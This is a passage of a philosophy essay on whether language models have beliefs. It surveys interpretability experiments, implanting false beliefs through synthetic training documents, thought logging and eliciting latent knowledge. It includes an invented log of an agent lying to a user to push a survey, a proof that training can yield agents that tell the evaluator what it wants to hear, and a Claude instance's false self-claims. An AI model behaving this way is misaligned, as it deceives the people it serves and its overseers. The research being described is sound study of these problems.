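Another experiment comes closer to testing for reusable parts. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" inside the model while it completed sentences about France's capital, language and continent. The same replacement produced the right answer for China in each case. Across sixteen types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or that its states for them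 may not line up with the directions for number words. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

### What reaches the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to a "global workspace". According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences. They found that these directions usually account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

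One of their experiments makes it harder to say what a model believes. The model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. Asked what language the passage was in, it answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

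In 1978 Stich distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states, which help the mind function but are largely cut off from inference and conscious access. For example, a speaker's brain may register a rule of grammar that she could never state or reason from. By that standard, the altered model believed that the passage was French, and some more isolated state kept its writing in Spanish. Schwitzgebel could say that the model only partly believed that the passage was French, because only some of its dispositions fit that belief. Stich's description seems more informative here, since the conflicting dispositions come from two kinds of processing. But it assumes that only states available for inference should count as beliefs.

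The researchers also suppressed the ten most active directions at each point in the text, across a range of layers. When suppression was heaviest, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on a standard multiple-choice test barely changed. Performance on mathematical problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working. A written step can apparently replace one that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

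### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Exchanging activations changes a model's reasoning about one text, while editing its weights can change its answers about a subject from then on. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered an older GPT model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They treated part of the network as a lookup table. The network produces a list of numbers, k, for "Eiffel Tower". Multiplying k by a table of weights, W, gives another list, Wk, from which later layers get "Paris". The researchers found new weights, W′, such that W′k led to "Rome", and changed the results for other inputs as little as they could.

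After the edit, the model gave the new location even when the question was worded differently, and it described the tower as near other sights in Rome. But the edit worked in only one direction. A question about Rome's landmarks begins with "Rome", which does not produce k, so the model may never use the altered entry. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested how edits like this affect related facts and found that the methods of the time often failed to change those facts consistently.

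Editing a model can also change answers that the edit should not affect. In 2023, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues examined a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome. The model was liable to say that Barack Obama was born in Rome after a sentence that merely mentioned the Louvre. A person who falsely believed that the Louvre was in Rome would not conclude this. In this case, the edit had produced something much more like an association than a belief.

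The one-way edit resembles a failure that Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse" in 2023. They trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and the models then could not answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. GPT-4 identified a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but identified the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. It could reverse the relevant statement when that statement was in the prompt, so the failure concerned how the models stored facts during training.

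These results are old, but the tendency persisted in 2025. That year, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that models had trouble with reversals after further training on a set of facts, but did much better if the facts were in the prompt. Adding a model's written inferences to the training data reduced the problem. LLaDA's developers reported the same year that their language model, which fills in missing words anywhere in a text, largely avoided the problem when completing poems in reverse order. So the curse comes from a common way of training networks and does not apply to all of them. It is hard to detect in a large commercial model because the training text may state a fact in both directions.

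### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried a different way of giving a model a false belief. They wrote a detailed account of a world in which the falsehood was true. The detail avoids a problem with the Eiffel Tower example, where it is unclear what should follow from the tower being in Rome unless we know whether it was built there or moved. They then had a language model turn the account into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on these together with ordinary web pages.

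In one case the documents implied that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the falsehood affected tasks that did not mention it, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Ovens that run hotter wear out sooner, so a model that believed the falsehood should give a higher estimate.

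Across 24 false statements, the trained models often drew such consequences. A recent version of the direct editing method did poorly. Models given the falsehood in their instructions did well on indirect tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. By contrast, most of the trained models' false beliefs survived both a warning that their training had included something false and an argument with another model that pointed out contradictions.

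The researchers implanted six falsehoods in another model, Qwen3-32B, and encouraged it to reason at length and look for contradictions, but this made little difference. In one case it noted that recipes commonly recommend 350°F and still settled on the implanted 450°F. This is disappointing if inference is supposed to correct errors, though people with firm beliefs also tend to reason their way back to them.

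The method worked less well for falsehoods that conflicted with basic knowledge. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the model used this false law in physics problems. But it could identify the mistake when the researchers showed it a text containing the false law and asked what was wrong. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that the model has the true law in one fragment and the false law in another. On Schwitzgebel's view, the model is somewhere between believing the false law and not believing it.

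The researchers also probed the models' internal states. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. A stricter test used a smaller model and probes trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes picked out most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training. As Slocum and colleagues acknowledge, a probe's ability to pick out a falsehood does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieves it. The probe might detect that the training documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

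Slocum and colleagues' work supports a distinction between repeating a statement and relying on it, but gives less support to any particular view of how the model stores what it relies on. They found that the variety of documents strongly affected how widely a falsehood spread. This might be because the documents taught the model a single reusable fact, or because they taught it many separate links.

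### What each side concedes about inference

Deflationists about content have to accept that some transitions depend on intermediate states that many tasks can use. Associations between the words of questions and answers cannot explain why the same replacement, of the "France" direction with the "China" direction, makes the model give China's capital, language and continent while the text still contains "France". Egan can describe the "China" direction by its causes and effects, and add that training arranged those effects to match facts about China. The name "China" would then be a gloss. Gurnee and colleagues' method of finding directions suits her view, since they define each one by its effect on the model's words.

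Realists reply that the answers fit together because the state represents China. But they must concede that a process can preserve truth in a narrow task without logical symbols, as the wiring for the four cups did. The exchanges also don't show that the model computes with symbols. Chalmers, who accepts structured representation but rejects symbolic computation, could accept all these results. The exchanges don't settle whether "China" is about a country or about what people write about it, though a state that gives true answers to many new questions is harder to treat as just a record of phrases.

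Deflationists about belief have less to revise, because Schwitzgebel already counts drawing conclusions among a believer's dispositions. But they must accept that a correct answer is weak evidence of belief when the system infers nothing else from it. The model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome had a few of the dispositions that go with believing what it said, and the model that recommended baking at 450°F had many more. Realists who think a belief is either stored or not can explain such differences by how widely a system uses what it has stored. They then need to say how widely a system must use stored information to count as believing it. Dispositionalists answer a similar question by allowing belief to come in degrees.

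## What different uses of "believes" require of an AI system

People have different reasons for asking whether a model really believes that cakes bake at 450°F. A bakery that uses the model wants to predict its advice. A safety researcher may want to know whether the model answers 450°F while treating 350°F as correct. Some philosophers think that a system with beliefs and desires can be harmed, so for them the answer affects how people ought to treat the model. A pattern in the model's behaviour might be enough to predict its advice and still leave the other questions open.

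### Predicting what a system will do

Decision theorists often infer people's credences, or degrees of belief, from their choices, and they can apply the same method to an AI system. Suppose a language agent plans Maria's errands and is unsure whether the library is open on a public holiday. The trip is worth £8 to Maria if the library is open, and wastes time she values at £*c* if it is shut. If *p* is the agent's credence that the library is open, the expected value of the trip is 8*p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* > *c*/(8 + *c*).

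| Cost of a wasted trip | The trip is worth making if the credence is above |
|---|---|
| £2 | 0.2 |
| £8 | 0.5 |
| £32 | 0.8 |

If the agent recommends the trip at £2 and £8 but not at £32, its credence is apparently between 0.5 and 0.8. Researchers can then predict that it will recommend the trip at £1 and advise against it at £72. The method would fail if the agent recommended the trip at £32 but not at £8, because no single credence would fit both choices.

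Even consistent choices don't determine the agent's credence, because the calculation assumes that the agent cares about Maria's wasted time as much as she does. An agent with a credence of 0.67 that gives her time its full weight makes the same choices as one with a credence of 0.5 that gives it half the weight. Someone who only wants to predict the agent can use either description.

Jessica's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) makes fun of the arguments that this kind of work provokes. Her speaker tries to infer a language model's utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the model prefers them, from its reported beliefs and medical decisions. The audience objects to the word "beliefs", and the speaker tries several substitutes, ending with "pseudo-probability vectors". The speaker's best reply is that people's stated probabilities also depend on how one asks, and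 often break the rules of probability. One reader compared the work to John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace bus engines. Rust modelled those decisions from Zurcher's behaviour, and others can use the model without talking to him. Another reader worried that "belief" invites people to think of a language model as a person. That is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't make the predictions any worse.

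A stable pattern is therefore enough for prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have one, although they think models' behavior in games suggests plans of action. They also treat representation as mainly a question about the model, and dispositions to act as mainly one about the chatbot built on it. This distinction matters for the errand agent, which might choose consistently only because a separate file stores Maria's preferences. A user could still predict the agent's choices, but would be wrong to expect the same ones from the model without the file.

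Critics often treat unstable performance as evidence that a model lacks an ability altogether. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the robustness strategy. They compare it to the reasoning of a tutor who learns that a student with excellent arithmetic marks does no better than chance on other teachers' tests, and begins to suspect cheating. They accept that such failures can be informative but warn that a failure may have a cause other than a missing ability. Models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. Models have also given the stock answer to an old riddle, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even when the wording says that the mother is dead. Many people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and answer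 without noticing that the ark was Noah's.

These examples are a good defence of the claim that a model can have an ability and sometimes fail to use it. They are less helpful to a user who needs to predict when the model will fail. She can add the exceptions to the attribution, as Dennett allowed, if they are few and regular, but she learns very little from attributing the ability if they are numerous and unpredictable.

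Grzankowski and his co-authors also answer the objection that a language model only predicts the next token, so there is no need to mention beliefs. They reply that this description would fit any output and so can't be used to predict a particular one. In a Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Suppose a model says that Sally will look in the basket. Next-token prediction is compatible with the model either succeeding or failing when the characters and hiding places are new. If it can keep track of what people believe, it should succeed, whereas if it has only matched surface patterns, it may fail.

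Realists also want to explain why attributing beliefs to people predicts their behavior. Fodor held that everyday psychology predicts so well because beliefs and desires really exist inside people. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that the same reasoning could support realism about chatbots, since people also predict what chatbots will do by attributing beliefs and goals to them. This argument gives realists a reason to look for inner states in chatbots, but Block's machine, which converses by looking up stored answers, shows that they might not find any.

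### When a system's words may mislead

Shevlin also describes an instance of Claude that made plainly false statements about itself while running a vending machine in Anthropic's offices. It claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Even a model's plausible descriptions of its thoughts and feelings would probably appear whether or not it had any, because its training text is full of people describing theirs.

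In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes to interpret AI systems by finding their propositional attitudes. He argues that it isn't enough to find which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents a certain group as often being denied loans might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

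His main challenge to researchers is "thought logging", which means building systems that record an AI system's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. The following invented entry describes the errand agent at 5:20 pm, just before it tells Maria that the library closes at seven.

| Attitude | Proposition |
|---|---|
| Belief, credence 0.95 | The library closes at six |
| Belief, credence 0.9 | Maria will leave now if she learns this |
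| Goal | Maria completes a customer survey before she leaves |
| Intention | Tell Maria that the library closes at seven |

If the entry is accurate, the agent is lying to Maria. A list of active concepts, such as "library", "six", "seven" and "survey", could not have shown this, because the same concepts might be active in an agent that had confused the closing times of two libraries.

Chalmers regards a complete log as a long-term project and expects partial progress first. He allows the log to contain "generalized propositional attitudes", which need not be mental states. A thermostat may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70 degrees, even if it doesn't believe or want anything. A researcher could therefore use the log to catch the errand agent without first deciding whether it has a mind.

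To fill in such a log, a researcher has to infer attitudes from physical facts. Chalmers compares this to the problem of "radical interpretation". David Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. In Donald Davidson's version, the interpreter could use only facts about behaviour. Chalmers focuses mainly on methods that use internal mechanisms, which are closer to Lewis's version.

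Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think this research relies too heavily on examining systems' internal states. They criticise researchers for listing the typical features of belief, finding an internal state that has them, and concluding that it is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief-like states are one such list. Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet criteria like these and be an acceptance rather than a belief, using a term from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it.

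Belief is supposed to respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptance can vary with the stakes. For example, Maria believes that the library closes at six, but on a day when a late return would cost her £100, she plans as though it closed at half past five. She has the same evidence about the closing time, but more to lose if she is wrong. Researchers could test an agent by first raising the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, and then changing the evidence while keeping the stakes fixed. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones in a single setting can't distinguish belief from acceptance.

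Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start from a system's behaviour across many contexts and combine this with tools for looking inside the system. They compare this with neuroscience, where others have argued that nobody can understand the brain by studying neurons without studying behaviour. They also point out that what researchers find depends on the concepts they bring. Probes of the Othello network gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified squares as "mine" or "yours" or as "black" or "white".

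This is a strong argument against relying on a single probe, but a weaker one against thought logging. Researchers could run their probes in many contexts, varying the stakes and the evidence each time. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that someone might design suitable data for this, though they think it would be a research project in itself. Behaviour can also mislead, because an agent that wanted to hide its beliefs might behave in every test as though it believed something else. Researchers need behavioural tests to establish what an inner state does, but the inner state is most useful to them when they can't trust behaviour.

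Another objection is that there may be no unique set of attitudes to log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies an old argument from W. V. Quine and Davidson to Chalmers's proposal. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might make equally good sense of everything an agent does, even if the agent is ideally rational. The log would then depend on the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or find stricter constraints.

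The errand agent is a small example, since one log could record a credence of 0.67 and another a credence of 0.5 and less concern for Maria's time. Looking inside the agent may help researchers choose between these logs, if they can find separate states for the credence and the concern and alter one at a time. Some indeterminacy may remain, as it did with the toad's perceptual state, but a log can be useful even if it isn't the only reasonable one. If every reasonable log records that the agent believed the library closed at six but told Maria seven, it doesn't matter that the logs differ on the exact credence. The indeterminacy is a serious problem only if one reasonable log shows a lie and another shows an honest mistake.

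### Training a system to report what it believes

Developers might not need a log if they could train a system to report its beliefs honestly. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking. Friedl, Ward and colleagues define the problem precisely in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

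Their example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Someone asks it whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. The answer is truthful if it matches the weather, and honest if it gives what the system considers most probable. Formally, an answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if, for every alternative *y*′,

Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *y*′ | observations),

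where Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. If the agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.7, then "sunny" is the honest answer, even if the day was overcast.

Developers can't reward honesty directly, because they can't see the agent's beliefs. But they can reward true answers to questions that they are able to check. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, a capable enough agent that is in a position to work out the answer is honest exactly when it is truthful. This makes rewarding true answers look promising. Their main result shows why it may still fail. It rests on these assumptions:

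- The agent's model contains the same variables as the world, and each question clearly refers to one of them.
- The agent is never mistaken about what it observes.
- The evaluator gives correct feedback throughout training but would make mistakes in some situations outside it.
- The agent does as well as possible by the training objective in every situation that training covers, and the training method has no preference among the agents that do.

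Under these assumptions, training may produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer that the evaluator would consider correct. Suppose an engineer correctly labels 1,000 computer programs as working or faulty. One agent learns to report whether a program works, and another learns to report what the engineer would say. They give identical answers on all 1,000 programs, so training doesn't favor either one. They disagree only later, when a program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer also makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that does as well as possible will be dishonest.

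The impossibility result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. A training method might favour the honest agent for some other reason, for instance because that agent is simpler. The result also concerns feedback that depends only on what the agent does. Friedl and colleagues suggest that methods for looking inside the agent could provide a different kind of feedback. A good thought log would be ideal for this, but researchers would have to check it against cases they understand, and a probe trained on the engineer's labels might learn to track the engineer's opinion.

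The assumption about shared variables matters most to the dispute over content. It guarantees that the agent has a belief specifically about sunshine, so there is a fact about whether it reported that belief honestly. Friedl and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponded to the question. On a view like Egan's, pairing an inner state with "sunshine" is part of a gloss. She could still say that the errand agent lied, because under any sensible gloss its answer conflicts with the state that guides its planning. In less familiar cases, whether an agent lied might depend on which gloss we choose. A realist avoids this problem only if the state's content is determinate enough to settle the question.

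### From desires to wellbeing

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use belief and desire to argue that some AI systems may deserve moral consideration. Their argument concerns language agents, such as the Smallville characters, which keep notes in English. The most direct form of the argument has five steps.

1. Language agents have beliefs and desires.
2. Getting what one desires is good for the one who has the desire.
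3. Anything that can have a good of this kind has wellbeing.
4. So language agents have wellbeing.
5. Wellbeing matters morally, so it would be wrong to lower an agent's wellbeing without some benefit that makes up for it.

Belief comes into step 1 because many philosophers define belief and desire together. On a view that comes from Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The character who wanted a Valentine's Day party invited guests because, if its beliefs about Smallville were true, doing so would lead to a party. The argument implies that if nobody came, something bad happened to the character.

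Step 2 is a popular theory of wellbeing but not the only one. "Objective list" theories hold that things such as knowledge and achievement are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents can have these goods too. Belief matters more directly here, because knowledge usually requires belief. Hedonists think only pleasure makes a life go well. Language agents probably lack pleasure if it is a distinctive feeling, but they might have it if being pleased is partly wanting things to be as they are.

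Step 1 fails if language agents have only quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which are patterns that make their behaviour interpretable. Someone could reply that satisfying a quasi-desire is also good for the system, but this needs a separate defence. Few people think that a thermostat is better off when the room reaches 70 degrees. An interpretationist can keep step 1 by saying that a sufficiently rich quasi-desire is a desire. Step 2 then becomes harder to defend, because the theory is plausible when applied to people, whose desires involve much more than a useful pattern.

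Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a version of this worry. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to do something from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only genuine attraction matters to wellbeing, so a man with a compulsion to turn on every radio he sees gains nothing by doing so. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning towards its basic goals. That would exclude the compulsion, but it treats attraction as a matter of how the agent reasons, and many people would say that attraction also involves feeling something.

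The argument raises a further difficulty for deflationists about content. Whether someone gets what she wants depends on the content of her desire. If the party is only simulated, a desire for "a party in Smallville" is satisfied, but a desire for "a real party" is not. If theorists assign the content for their own purposes, then whether the agent's life went well seems to depend on those purposes too, which is hard to accept. Someone who combined Egan's view with step 2 would face the same problem when assessing people's lives.

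If wellbeing requires consciousness, the argument fails at step 3 unless language agents are conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that these agents might be conscious. By the standard of global workspace theory, a Smallville character may already be conscious because many parts of the system can use its notes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also reject the claim that wellbeing requires consciousness, since a person's desires can come true while she sleeps, and she might say on waking that her life has improved. Finally, they imagine a being that acts exactly like a human but has no experiences. If this being lacks wellbeing, they argue, it would be odd if a single constant experience of a white visual field were enough to provide it.

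The thought experiment shows that the kind of consciousness a being has matters, and someone who favours the requirement can accept this. She can say that a satisfied desire is good for someone only if they can consciously care about what they want. The white field has nothing to do with caring about anything, whereas the sleeper does care about her life, although not at that moment. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call special definitions of desire "ad hoc" when they are introduced to save the requirement, but Heathwood has an independent reason to distinguish genuine attraction from a mere disposition.

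They also have to explain why the characters in a carefully planned novel don't have wellbeing. They answer with the example of a puppet. The puppeteer's thoughts about what the puppet should do explain each of its movements, so the desires belong to the puppeteer. They suggest that an agent's behaviour must not depend in this way on another mind's thoughts about that behaviour. A language agent seems to pass this test, since no person decides each thing it does. But the test would be harder to apply if the model itself had a mind and were playing the agent as a character. They also doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent, so instability matters to moral standing as well as to prediction.

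Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the possibility that some AI systems have wellbeing is serious enough to call for great caution, though they don't claim to have proved that any do. This is reasonable if step 1 is at least plausible, but the caution has to take into account doubt about every disputed step. A person who gives steps 1, 2 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion a probability of only 0.125 based on this argument, which is still far from zero.

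### Belief without consciousness

Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism, where "inflationism" is the view that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are right. They argue that people's readiness to attribute beliefs and desires to chatbots gives us some reason to accept those attributions, unless there is good evidence against them. They apply this argument more readily to states that require little of a system, such as belief, desire and knowledge, than to consciousness, which many theorists think requires a highly integrated system.

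Their example of an undemanding account is Fodor's, on which a belief is an inner state with the right content and the right causal powers. They say that even if human belief involves more, a model that meets these conditions has an "F-belief", a lean but genuine kind of mental state. This proposal is useful because it tells us what to look for. However, Fodor's account is undemanding only if inner states can easily have content. A realist who requires strong content will want to know what determines the content of an F-belief, and a dispositionalist will ask whether one isolated F-belief is enough to make something a believer.

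The appeal to ordinary practice is less secure, because people also attribute consciousness to chatbots. In a survey across 70 countries that Shevlin cites, about a third of participants said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. If people's attributions of belief are evidence that chatbots have beliefs, their attributions of consciousness seem to be some evidence that chatbots are conscious. Grzankowski and his co-authors can reply that we have reason to discount the attributions of consciousness because consciousness is a demanding property. But then the distinction between the two cases rests mainly on a theory of consciousness, not on ordinary practice.

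Shevlin asks whether AI systems have mental states, and whether people should talk as though they do. He sets aside both consciousness and demanding theories of content, and describes three frameworks.

- On the "mindless machines" view, attributing mental states to language models is both false and inappropriate.
- On the "mere roleplayers" view, it is useful in the way that discussing a fictional character's motives is useful, but it isn't literally true.
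- On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, language models may literally have limited states similar to beliefs, desires and intentions.

Against the "mindless machines" view, Shevlin argues that describing a model's calculations need not rule out describing it in psychological terms. Scientists can explain how people sense temperature by describing nerve cells, for example, and also by describing what the sense is for. Against the "mere roleplayers" view, he argues that a human actor's real intentions explain what the character does. If a chatbot has no mental states, something else has to explain why we can predict its character so well. Training on human text may explain much of this, but he finds that explanation less convincing for an agent that searches the web, takes in new information and works with other agents.

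Shevlin is most sympathetic to the view that language models are minimal cognitive agents. He distinguishes "shallow" psychological concepts, which don't require a particular mechanism, from "deep" ones such as nausea, which do. He thinks belief is fairly shallow, because explorers who met an alien civilisation without emotions or sensations like ours could hardly describe what the aliens were doing without mentioning beliefs. Shevlin concedes that realists who define belief by features of human psychology will probably exclude language models. He suggests that these realists may be studying a narrower kind of state, just as a biologist who studied only vertebrate eyes would miss how insects see.

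He also proposes to measure belief along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence, how freely it enters into inferences and how much emotion goes with it. A language model might score well on inference and have no emotion, and a chess computer would score well only within chess. This fits Schwitzgebel's view that belief comes in degrees, and it lets researchers report more than a yes or a no. They would still have to decide which dimensions matter for a given purpose. Emotion is irrelevant to predicting what an agent will say about the library, but it may be the most important dimension for deciding whether anyone can harm the agent.

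A deflationist about belief and a realist would set different requirements for each use.

| Use of "believes" | Deflationist about belief | Realist |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting and explaining behaviour | Choices and statements that are stable enough for the attribution to predict new ones | A stable pattern for prediction; for explanation, an inner state whose content helps to cause the behaviour |
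| Finding out what a system takes to be true | The same pattern across contexts and stakes, including where nobody can check the system's answers | An inner state with content determinate enough for the system's statements to match or contradict it |
| Deciding whether a system has moral standing | A rich pattern of desire as well as belief, and a reason to think that satisfying such desires is good for the system; also consciousness, if wellbeing requires it | Desires with strong content, and a reason to think that satisfying them is good for the system; also consciousness, if wellbeing requires it |
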